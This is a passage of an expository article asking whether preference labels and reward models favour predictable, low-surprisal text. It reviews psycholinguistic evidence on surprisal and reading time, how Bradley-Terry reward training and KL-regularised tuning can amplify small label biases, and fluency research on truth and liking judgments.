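# Do reward models learn a preference for text that is easy to read? Surprisal, reading effort and bias in preference data

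## Surprisal, preference labels and reward models: the background

A reward model is a language model trained to predict, with a single score, how much people would like an answer. Its training data are comparisons in which people say which of two answers they prefer. Developers use the scores to train AI assistants, so if the comparisons favour a feature that has nothing to do with being right or useful, the assistant may produce more of it. Predictability may be one such feature. Readers slow down at words they did not expect, so a predictable answer is easier to read, and people may prefer it for that reason alone.

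Suppose someone asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Two correct answers are "because the air pressure is lower" and "because thinner air bears down less on its surface", but most readers will find the wording of the first easier to predict. When people compare the two, do they prefer the first more than half the time? And does a reward model trained on many such comparisons learn to score the first higher?

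*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test that comes close to addressing this question. It has 102 prompts with several right answers each, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does badly on these prompts if its scores for "red" and "green" lie further apart than its scores for right and wrong answers. The test would catch a strong preference among equally good answers, whatever the cause. Finding out whether predictability is the cause first requires measuring predictability.

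### Surprisal, perplexity and the surprisal profile

At each point in a text, a language model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when the logarithm is natural; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

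A text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16 has surprisals of 1, 2 and 4 bits, which total 7 bits and average 2.33. Perplexity converts this average into a number of options. It is 2 raised to the average in bits (or e raised to the average in nats), which is about 5 here. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices at each token, and the cube root of 2 × 4 × 16 is 5.04. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) points out that surprisals, unlike perplexities, add up along a text. This makes surprisal easier to work with.

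Now take a second text, in which each of the three tokens has a probability of about 1/5.

| | Surprisal of each token (bits) | Total | Average | Perplexity | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 1, 2, 4 | 7 | 2.33 | 5.04 | 4 |
| Second text | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 7 | 2.33 | 5.04 | 2.33 |

Total and average surprisal do not distinguish these texts, but their surprisal profiles differ. A surprisal profile is the way surprisal is spread over a text, including its average, variation and peaks. In *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025) write the profile as a list with one value per token. They start from the hypothesis that speakers spread information as evenly as grammar allows, but real texts are less even than that. In all six languages they studied, surprisal rose and fell at regular intervals, which often matched the units of the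 discourse.

Whether the profile matters to a reader depends on how effort relates to surprisal. If effort is proportional to surprisal, the two texts above take the same total effort to read, and a preference for the even one would need another explanation. For instance, one severe difficulty might put readers off more than several small ones.

Text with low surprisal can still be badly written. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexity of several machine-written continuations. A repetitive continuation and one in very simple language have the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed sentence in which "carrot" modifies "sound" has the highest. Optimising heavily for a reward based on low surprisal would therefore favour repetition.

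### Why length, prompt and reader model matter

Every token adds some surprisal, so a text's total surprisal grows with its length. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 925 Reddit stories of about 100 to 2,500 tokens. The total rose roughly in a straight line, by 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token, which is a perplexity of about 13. If total surprisal is used to measure difficulty, nearly any long answer will therefore look harder than nearly any short one.

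Average surprisal, by contrast, usually falls as a text gets longer, because the first tokens are hard to predict with so little context. Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, ran news articles in English and Arabic through versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Surprisal per word dropped sharply at the start in every collection, then kept falling slowly in one and rose a little before levelling off in another. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) also reports lower averages for longer sentences, and adjusts for length before comparing them.

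Suppose the first 20 tokens of any answer carry 6 bits of surprisal each and all later tokens carry 3 bits each. A 50-token answer then has a total surprisal of 210 bits and an average of 4.2 bits per token, while a 200-token answer has a total of 660 and an average of 3.3. The longer answer's total is about three times as high and its average is about a fifth lower, even though its style is no more predictable. Any study that compares surprisal with preference therefore has to account for length first, especially because people and reward models are known to favour long answers.

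An answer's surprisal also depends on the text before it. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 after a question about the capital of France and 1 in 10,000 as the first word of a text, its surprisal is 0.15 bits with the question and 13.3 bits without it. Verma and colleagues found a smaller effect when they put an article's title before its text. The title lowered surprisal at the start but made little difference after 100 words. More distant text can also lower surprisal. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), the perplexity of three long-context models kept falling as the preceding text grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. People who compare answers have normally read the prompt, so the relevant measure is the surprisal of the answer given the prompt. By that measure, an answer that echoes the wording of the question will tend to look easy to read.

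The surprisal of a text also depends on the reader model, the language model that a researcher uses to compute it. The reader model stands in for the expectations of a human reader, which nobody can observe directly. Verma and colleagues got lower surprisal from larger versions of GPT-2, and lower still after further training on the kind of articles they were measuring. The unit of measurement varies too. Psychologists usually work with words, while language models work with tokens, and in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) criticize the ad hoc procedures that researchers use to convert between them. A word with a surprisal of 6 bits averages 6 bits per token if the model treats it as one token, and 3 if the model splits it in two.

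The language model that best predicts text is not necessarily the best model of human readers. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) tuned GPT-2 so that its surprisal values matched human reading times more closely, and it became worse at predicting the next word. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, shows that, under mild conditions, a valid language model can be built to fit any pattern of reading difficulty. The model gives each possible next word a probability proportional to e raised to minus its difficulty, so its surprisal matches the difficulty exactly, apart from a baseline that varies with the context. The claim that difficulty follows surprisal therefore predicts nothing unless the language model is chosen on independent grounds.

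The warning also applies to preferences. A researcher who tries twenty reader models and reports the one whose surprisal best matches the labels has shown little. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found that the link between average surprisal and reading ease varied less across reader models when the content of the texts was held constant. This is somewhat reassuring, because two answers to one prompt are closer in content than two unrelated texts, although they rarely say exactly the same thing.

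### How preferences become scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers collect these pairs. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, labellers talked with a model and marked their preference between two possible replies. Anthropic's scale had eight points, so labellers could not mark a tie; other scales have five, with a tie in the middle. For training, the developers reduced the eight points to a win or a loss.

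The chosen answer only has to seem better to the labeller than the one next to it, and sometimes both are right or both are wrong. Because the choice is forced, something other than merit must decide between equally good answers. Once the rating on the scale is converted to a win or a loss, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. If ease of reading affects the labels at all, it should do so in these close calls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that labellers work under time pressure and may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong.

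The usual way to turn labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the chance that answer A beats answer B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes reward model training as logistic regression on score differences, and calls the result a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device.

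To build the reward model, developers start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and often trained as an assistant too. They add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single score. The model scores both answers in a pair, and training adjusts it to reduce the loss, −log P(chosen beats rejected). The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and makes one pass through a set of human preference pairs in batches of 256. A single pass is standard because more can lead to overfitting, though Malik and colleagues found that eight of their eighteen best reward models had gone through the data twice.

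The loss does not distinguish good reasons for a label from bad ones. Suppose the more predictable answer wins 55% of a large set of pairs that match in every other respect. The loss is then lowest when the reward model scores the more predictable answer log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points, higher. This gap is small compared with the one that should separate a correct answer from a wrong one, but it could still matter because of how the scores are used next.

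Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt (Malik and colleagues used 16) and the program keeps the one with the highest score, however narrow the margin. In reinforcement learning, developers train the model to produce answers that score higher. To keep the model from drifting too far, the objective subtracts a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from where it started. In the exact solution to this objective, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

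With β at 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the lead of 0.20 becomes a factor of exp(4), or about 55. If the model used to give two answers equally often, it would now give the higher-scoring one about 55 times as often as the other. Real training runs may not reach this optimum, and the factor depends heavily on β and on the scale of the scores. Even so, a slight bias in the labels deserves attention because training can greatly amplify it.

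### The chain from surprisal to reward

The suspicion that reward models learn to favour easy reading rests on four claims:

1. Surprisal raises effort: words that are improbable in context take more work to read.
2. Effort lowers liking: people think less of a text that was harder to read, with its content held equal.
3. Liking shifts labels: that feeling survives the labelling instructions and changes which answer people choose.
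4. Labels shift the reward model: training picks up the tilt and turns it into higher scores for predictable text.

All four links have to hold, and each imperfect link weakens the overall relationship. If each were a correlation of 0.5 in a simple linear chain, surprisal and reward would correlate at only about 0.06. Labelling instructions alone could break the third link, since a labeller who is checking facts may not care how smoothly an answer reads.

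In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) found tentative evidence that reading behaviour and preference labels are related. They gave reward models information about eye movements, such as how long readers dwell on each word, and accuracy on human preference data rose by more than 10%. But software predicted those eye movements from the text, and nobody tracked the labellers' eyes. The gain in accuracy also doesn't show that people preferred the answers that took less effort to read.

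Preference labels could favour predictable text even if reading effort had no influence on labellers. Garbled sentences and off-topic remarks are both surprising and bad, so a perfectly fair labeller would choose the more predictable answer more often than not. Researchers therefore try to hold true quality fixed when they estimate a typicality weight, the coefficient that measures how strongly a text's log-likelihood raises its chance of being preferred.

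A reward model could favour predictable text even if the labels did not, because it starts as a language model. It has already been trained to tell probable text from improbable text before it is trained on any labels, and the new scoring layer builds on what it learned. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that identical preference data produced different preferences on different base models. Since the labels were the same, the people who wrote them could not have caused the difference, which the study traced to the probabilities the base models already assigned to words.

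## How surprisal relates to reading time

Nearly everyone completes "The children went outside to..." with "play", but almost nobody completes "My brother came inside to..." that way. The word makes sense in both sentences, but people read it faster in the first. In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) start from this pair and ask how much longer people take to read an unexpected word. Their results give a rough idea of how much effort a predictable answer could save the person judging it.

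### How researchers measure reading effort

Researchers measure reading time because they cannot observe effort directly. In self-paced reading, a participant presses a button to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. Only one word is visible at a time, so the reader cannot look ahead or go back. Eye-tracking allows more normal reading. It records how the eyes rest on one word (a fixation) and then jump to another, which gives researchers several measures.

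| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first time the eyes rest on the word |
| Gaze duration | All fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it |
| Go-past time | Everything from the first fixation on the word until the eyes move beyond it, including returns to earlier text |
| Total reading time | All fixations on the word, including later rereading |
| Skipping rate | How often readers pass over the word without fixating it |
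| Regression rate | How often the eyes jump back to earlier text |

*Oculomotor Behavior of L2 Readers with Typologically Distant L1 Background* classifies first fixations, gaze duration and skipping as early measures, and the other measures as late. Early measures mostly reflect how fast a reader recognises a word, while late measures also reflect difficulty fitting the word into the sentence.

A word often affects reading time on the words after it, which psychologists call spillover. In *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) note that the brain needs about 125 milliseconds to plan an eye movement, and that the signal from the eye takes another 50 to arrive. Unless the reader has already seen the word in peripheral vision, its surprisal can therefore have no effect for about the first 175 milliseconds. In Smith and Levy's eye-tracking data,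 an unexpected word slowed people down on that word and the next. In their self-paced data, the slowdown began on the next word and lasted until the third word after the unexpected one, but the total delay was nearly the same.

### From Hale and Levy to milliseconds per bit

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, trace the link between surprisal and reading time to Hale. In 2001, Hale modeled the reader as a probabilistic parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and proposed only that reading time should rise as probability falls. In 2008, Levy treated difficulty as the effort of shifting mental resources from some interpretations of a sentence to others, which determines the shape of the relationship between probability and reading time.

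The argument assumes that a reader partway through a sentence holds many possible interpretations, each with a probability. The next word eliminates some of them. If the remaining interpretations had a combined probability of p, their probabilities are each multiplied by 1/p so that they again add up to 1. The size of this update, measured as the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old, is the average logarithm of that factor, which is −log p. Since p is also the probability that this word would come next, the size of the update equals the word's surprisal. For example, a word that eliminates three quarters of the probability multiplies the rest by four and has a surprisal of 2 bits.

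A simpler theory is that readers guess each word in advance and lose a fixed amount of time when they guess wrong. The average delay is then proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's probability, so a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes practically as long to read as one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Surprisal theory predicts a longer reading time for the second word, because its surprisal is 3.3 bits higher. The review *Prediction in reading* explains that effort depends on ratios of probability on the logarithmic account, so going from 5% to 10% saves as much effort as going from 50% to 100%.

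Testing this requires good probability estimates for unlikely words. The traditional method, the cloze task, asks people to continue a sentence and counts their answers, which makes probabilities below 5% or 10% hard to measure. Smith and Levy used a trigram model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it. They chose it for how well it predicted text, not reading times. They then fitted flexible curves to two datasets, controlling for word length and frequency. In one, ten people read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text while their eye movements were tracked. In the other, 35 students read short passages of American English at their own pace.

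Reading time rose linearly with surprisal, from words that were nearly certain in context to words with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there. Nine of the ten eye-tracking participants showed the pattern individually. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) gives the slope from that study as 3.75 milliseconds per bit. A one-in-a-million word has a surprisal of about 20 bits, so it takes about 75 milliseconds longer to read than a word the reader was sure of.

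Smith and Levy also offered an explanation that does not depend on interpretations. If people process a word in fragments, the fragments' probabilities multiply to give the word's probability, while their processing times add up. The logarithm turns products into sums. Smith and Levy proved that, with enough fragments, almost any smooth relationship between a fragment's probability and its processing time produces a logarithmic curve for the whole word. The straight line is therefore good evidence about how much reading time increases with surprisal, but weaker evidence for Levy's account of why it does.

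### Eleven languages and six English datasets

Most early tests of how surprisal relates to reading time used English. Wilcox and colleagues used eye-tracking records from eleven languages in five families, including Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish. In each language, 29 to 54 native speakers read versions of the same 12 Wikipedia-style articles. The researchers estimated surprisal with mGPT, a multilingual language model, and with smaller models that they trained on one language each.

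For each language, the researchers fitted one regression that predicted reading times from word length and frequency, and another that also included surprisal. They then compared the two on words they had not used to fit either one. With mGPT, surprisal improved the predictions of gaze duration and total reading time in all eleven languages. Results for first fixations were less consistent, as expected, since these mostly reflect word recognition. Each extra bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds on the word itself and up to 2 on the next word. Allowing the relationship between surprisal and reading time to be curved did not improve the predictions.

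Surprisal improved predictions of reading time reliably but slightly. For gaze duration, adding surprisal from mGPT raised the regression's average log-likelihood per word by 0.012 to 0.040, so the probability density it gave each observed time was about 1% to 4% higher on average. Much of the variation in how long people look at a word has other causes.

Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) tested the shape of the curve relating surprisal to reading time in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*. They used six English datasets with over 2.2 million observations from self-paced reading, eye-tracking and the Maze task, in which readers choose the word that correctly continues the sentence. The researchers calculated surprisal with five language models, including GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, and used a flexible neural network to relate it to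 reading time. They also fitted versions of this network in which difficulty had to be proportional to raw probability or to a fixed power of surprisal, with exponents from 1/2 to 2.

Raw probability predicted reading time worst. A straight line relating surprisal to reading time (an exponent of 1) did best overall on held-out data, and the unconstrained curve was no better. Reading time kept rising as a word's probability fell below about 2%, whereas it should barely change in that range if readers were just guessing. The best-known evidence for the guessing theory came from a 2021 experiment by Brothers and Kuperberg with specially written sentences. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed those data with GPT-2, surprisal fit better there too.

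The first step in the argument, that surprising words take longer to read, therefore holds, at least for people reading ordinary prose. Most of the data are observational, and surprising words also tend to be rare. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) cites work by Opedal and colleagues in which word frequency alone could explain much of the apparent effect. But experiments that put the same word in different contexts, as with "play", show that context also matters.

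### What a surprisal gap costs in seconds

Zhong and colleagues measured 3.7 bits per token on Reddit stories, which is roughly 5 bits per word if a word averages 1.3 tokens. Suppose that one 200-word answer averages 5 bits per word and another averages 6. That is a sizeable difference in style, since one extra bit per word doubles the perplexity per word. The second answer has 200 more bits in total, so at 3.75 milliseconds per bit it takes 0.75 seconds longer to read.

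The table gives the extra reading time for other gaps. The low slope of 2 is the bottom of the range in Wilcox and colleagues' study. The high slope of 6 combines the study's largest effect on the word itself with its largest effect on the next word.

| Gap per word | Gap over 200 words | At 2 ms per bit | At 3.75 ms per bit | At 6 ms per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 100 bits | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.6 s |
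| 1 bit | 200 bits | 0.4 s | 0.75 s | 1.2 s |
| 3 bits | 600 bits | 1.2 s | 2.25 s | 3.6 s |

At four words a second, a 200-word answer takes 50 seconds to read. An extra 1 bit of surprisal per word adds about 1.5%, or 0.75 seconds, which is as long as it takes to read three more words. If labellers only wanted to save reading time, they would have a much stronger reason to prefer short answers than predictable ones, yet people are known to favour long answers.

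These slopes come from people who were reading articles to understand them. A labeller may skim, reread or compare two answers line by line, so the eye movements of people judging AI answers would be a better guide. A small delay also doesn't rule out a preference. Readers might notice a clumsy phrase that slows them by only a tenth of a second and hold it against the whole answer. If so, where the surprisal occurs would matter as well as how much there is.

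### Is evenly spread surprisal easier to read?

Uniform information density is the hypothesis that speakers and writers tend to spread surprisal evenly. One reason, proposed by Levy and Jaeger (2007), is that an even spread is easier to process. That would follow if difficulty grew faster than surprisal, because each peak would add more difficulty than the neighbouring dips remove.

The two earlier texts, one with surprisals of 1, 2 and 4 bits and the other with 2.33 bits throughout, are equally hard if difficulty is proportional to surprisal. If difficulty is proportional to surprisal squared, the uneven text has a difficulty of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 units and the even one 16.3, which makes the uneven text 29% harder. With an exponent of 4/3, it is only 6% harder.

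Studies have found little evidence that reading time rises faster than linearly with surprisal. Smith and Levy looked for upward curvature and found none, and Wilcox and colleagues found no advantage for curved relationships in any language. In Shain and colleagues' combined data, an exponent of 1 fit better than 4/3 or 2. They add that exponents close to 1 fit almost equally well, so reading times may never rule out a slight penalty for peaks in surprisal.

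One exception was the self-paced data from Natural Stories, a popular set of reading times, where an exponent of 4/3 did better. But Buxó-Lugo and colleagues report that the original release of those data misaligned reading times and words by one position. The maintainers posted a notice in May 2025, more than a year after Shain and colleagues published, so this exception needs rechecking. Larger exponents also did better when surprisal came from GPT-3 or GPT-J, another large model. Shain and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had seen some of the texts during training, which would lower its surprisal most for the hardest words and make a straight line appear to bend upwards.

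The most relevant evidence for the effect of surprisal peaks comes from acceptability judgments, which people make after reading a sentence. According to Shain and colleagues, a 2021 study by Meister and colleagues found its strongest support for a faster-than-linear penalty in these judgments, and more equivocal support in reading times. Choosing between two answers is also a judgment made after reading, so peaks could affect preferences even if they add no extra reading time. Shain and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet understand well how acceptability judgments relate to reading times.

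Smith and Levy suggest that spacing could also matter in another way. If difficult material keeps arriving faster than people can absorb it, they eventually can no longer follow the text. Surprisal would then need to be even over longer stretches, but a single spike would do little harm. One could test this with an answer that packs all its technical terms into one paragraph.

Readers also respond to how uncertain they are about the next word before they read it. Pimentel and colleagues measured this with contextual entropy, the average surprisal of the possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. In three of four English datasets, adding contextual entropy to surprisal improved predictions of reading time, and in two it predicted reading time better than surprisal did. Wilcox and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect across the languages they studied. Two answers with identical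 surprisal could therefore take different amounts of time to read if one leaves the reader less sure of what comes next.

### Sentences that readers must reanalyse

In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again when they reach "fell". The sentence means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. Psychologists call these garden-path sentences. They are a hard test for surprisal theory, which should account for the effort of abandoning an interpretation as well as the effort of reading an unusual word.

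*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the standard method. Researchers first use ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. They then use that rate to predict the slowdown on garden-path sentences. The predicted slowdown is far smaller than the measured one. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) cites a large study by Huang and colleagues in which surprisal accounted for only a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown in self-paced reading.

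A steeper slope would not solve the problem. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) reports earlier work in which no single slope could fit three types of garden path at once. In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026), word surprisal predicted that the hardest type, which includes the sentence about the horse, would be about as easy as the easiest type, such as "She knew the answer was wrong". A measure of how much each word changed the sentence structure the reader expected predicted the differences between types better, but it also underestimated their size.

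AI assistants seldom write sentences as awkward as the one about the horse. Still, when a convoluted answer makes people backtrack, its surprisal will underestimate how hard it is to read.

### Why larger models can fit readers worse

For years, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. According to Cotterell, Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that predictions of reading times improved as models grew and then got worse, and later work confirmed the decline in four model families and four sets of reading data. Shain and colleagues got better predictions from the smallest GPT-2 than from GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters. *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (Haller, Bolliger and Jaeger, 2024) found the same trend among five models on German data.

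Surprisal from large models may give poor estimates of reading time because the models learn to predict rare words far better than people can, according to one explanation summarised in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026). Suppose a large model gives the name of a chemical a probability of 1/2 where a reader would give it 1 in 1,000. The model's surprisal is 1 bit and the reader's is about 10. At 3.75 milliseconds per bit, the model implies a delay of about 4 milliseconds when the true delay is about 37. The same review notes that surprisal from large models underestimates reading times for names and overestimates them for function words such as "the" and "of".

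Recent work has mostly strengthened the finding that surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extended it to brain scans. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) tested whether large models fit badly because they had seen the experimental texts in training. According to Cotterell, the decline persisted in models whose training data excluded those texts. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* found that models predict reading times best when their predictions resemble those based on simple counts of word sequences.

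However, Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages* that better models fit reading times better. This may correspond to the rising part of Oh and Schuler's curve. Cotterell also mentions a 2025 study by Kuribayashi and colleagues in which the middle layers of large models still matched human reading well. Large models may therefore retain information that predicts reading times even when their final probabilities no longer match what people expect.

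Training a model as an assistant may widen the gap. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin reported in 2024 that next-word probabilities from instruction-tuned models often matched reading behaviour less well than those from base models. This complicates research on preferences, since the models that write and judge AI answers have usually been trained this way.

The effect of surprisal on reading time also varies between readers. Haller and colleagues combined reading times from 61 German speakers with their scores on 13 tests of memory, intelligence, attention and reading fluency. People with higher scores were generally less sensitive to surprisal, and the language models best matched readers with lower verbal intelligence. Haller and colleagues also cite a study in which surprisal from a model adapted to a specialist field better predicted how experts in that field read. A doctor who labels medical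 answers may easily read words that would slow other people down.

### The dispute over surprisal theory

In 2026 two papers criticized the way researchers use these models. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to treating language models as interchangeable sources of surprisal. They compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, which are similar in size. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia were very close, with a correlation of 0.92, but the two models reached them differently. In the early layers, Pythia's top predictions were mostly fragments of code and punctuation, while GPT-2's were largely common words. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that a good fit to reading times explains little about how people read unless researchers can say what the model represents. As a warning, they point to the Natural Stories dataset, which over 120 papers cite. Analyses of it had succeeded even though the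 reading times were matched to the wrong words.

Cotterell replies that this argument would count against any test of an abstract theory, since every such test has to measure the theory's quantities with some particular tool. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that the problem is specific to "black box" models. Cotterell counters that they never define a black box or show why a neural network is one and a grammar-based parser is not.

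Cotterell's own objection is that the theory is tautological, because it predicts nothing without independent grounds for choosing the language model. Cotterell argues that researchers had tacitly assumed that the right model is the one closest to the text people write. This assumption made the theory testable, since models that predict text better should then also predict reading times better. The largest models fit reading times poorly, which counts against the assumption.

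One defence is that people predict as well as they can with limited memory and attention, so a perfect predictor should not match them. Cotterell accepts this but says researchers must specify the limits in advance, from evidence other than reading times. Otherwise they can explain any mismatch by inventing a new limit. In one promising approach, the model forgets parts of the context, as people do. Hahn and colleagues used it in 2022 to make predictions about complicated nested sentences, and three experiments supported them. But the underlying probabilities still came from GPT-2, and nobody had justified that choice on psychological grounds.

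Another defence is that scientists never test a theory in isolation. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration also predicts nothing until someone specifies the forces. Cotterell answers that physicists fix their force laws beforehand and apply them to new cases, which is how they found Neptune. The same method led astronomers to posit Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, and Cotterell thinks recent work on surprisal looks more like that search. The example is *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, which trained models on reading times for garden-path sentences until surprisal reproduced the slowdown. The tuned models still failed to reproduce another well-known effect, the extra difficulty of "the reporter who the senator attacked" compared with "the reporter who attacked the senator".

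Neither criticism overturns the basic finding. Smith and Levy chose their model before looking at reading times, so their test could have failed, and later studies have found the same linear relationship with other models and in other languages. Shain and colleagues claim only that surprisal is one important source of difficulty among several. The criticisms apply more strongly to the practice of taking surprisal from any available model and treating it as a measure of effort.

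### Surprisal as a stand-in for a labeller's effort

A study of preference data that uses a large modern model to compute surprisal will misjudge reading effort in predictable ways. It will underrate the difficulty of rare names and technical terms, which the model predicts better than most labellers do, and of sentences that force people to backtrack. It may also treat text written by a similar model as exceptionally easy, because similar models make similar predictions, which human readers may not share.

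If labellers prefer answers to which a large model gives high probability, the reason could be that those answers take less effort to read. But the model's probabilities also reflect factual knowledge and familiarity with the style of AI assistants. It would be evidence for the effort explanation if surprisal from a small base model predicted the labellers' choices at least as well, and stronger evidence if their own reading times did. If only the large model's probabilities predicted the choices, the cause would more likely be something other than ease of reading.

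## Does harder reading lower a text's rating?

Reading time measures the effort a text takes to read, not what readers think of it. People slow down at a clumsy sentence, but also at a surprising fact or the key step in a proof. Whether extra effort makes people like a text less therefore needs separate evidence. Psychologists have gathered a good deal of it since the 1960s, mostly with trivia statements, symbols and typefaces. More recently, researchers have recorded the eye movements of people judging AI answers.

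### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easy a text or image feels to take in. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) argues that this ease is mildly pleasant, and that people who do not notice where the feeling comes from attribute it to whatever they are looking at. Readers can also treat ease as a sign that a statement is true. Familiar statements are easier to process, and people usually hear a true statement more often than any particular false one.

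In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether legibility affects what people judge to be true. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. Since colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, legibility must have influenced some of the judgments.

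Most research on fluency and truth uses repetition instead of colour. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of plausible but obscure statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements that were repeated across sessions, whether true or false, and stayed level for the others. In *The Truth About the Truth*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) estimated that repeated statements were rated about half a standard deviation truer than new ones.

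This effect has replicated well. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) reports a preregistered study of 567 participants, in which repeated statements averaged 4.52 on a seven-point truth scale and new ones 4.14. The gap was largest when the second rating came soon after the first reading and shrank over a month.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew. But Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) prevented this by asking people to judge accuracy when they first read a statement, provided they knew enough to do so. A labeller who checks facts while reading may be protected in the same way, though perhaps not if they lack the relevant knowledge.

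In *Mix Me a List*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009) found that repetition made statements seem truer when people saw them mixed with new ones, but not when every statement was a repeat. People seem to respond more to a difference in ease than to ease itself. A preference pair usually contains such a difference, because the labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and one is usually easier to read.

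For liking, the classic evidence is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things simply because they have seen them before. Zajonc (1968) showed people invented words and Chinese-like characters up to 25 times and asked them to guess how good the meanings were. The more often they had seen an item, the better they expected its meaning to be. Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. But *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rose with exposure and then fell.

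Oppenheimer (2006) studied a task closer to judging prose. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* reports five experiments on how writing affects how intelligent its author seems. In one, Oppenheimer took essays by applicants to graduate school and replaced ordinary words with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Readers thought less of the applicants as the words got longer. In another, simplifying the long words of a dissertation abstract made its author seem more intelligent. Hard-to-read type also made the author seem less intelligent, but not when the difficulty had an obvious cause, such as a printer low on toner.

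The toner result fits the idea that ease misleads people only when they do not see its source. It also suggests a limit on the effect in preference data, since a labeller who attributes the difficulty to the topic may not mark the answer down.

### From typefaces and trivia to surprisal

None of these experiments measured surprisal. Some changed it by accident, and others left it alone.

| What the experimenters changed | Judgment affected | Effect on surprisal |
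|---|---|---|
| Colour contrast or typeface | Truth, author's intelligence | None |
| Repetition of a statement | Truth | Large fall, but people may also remember the statement |
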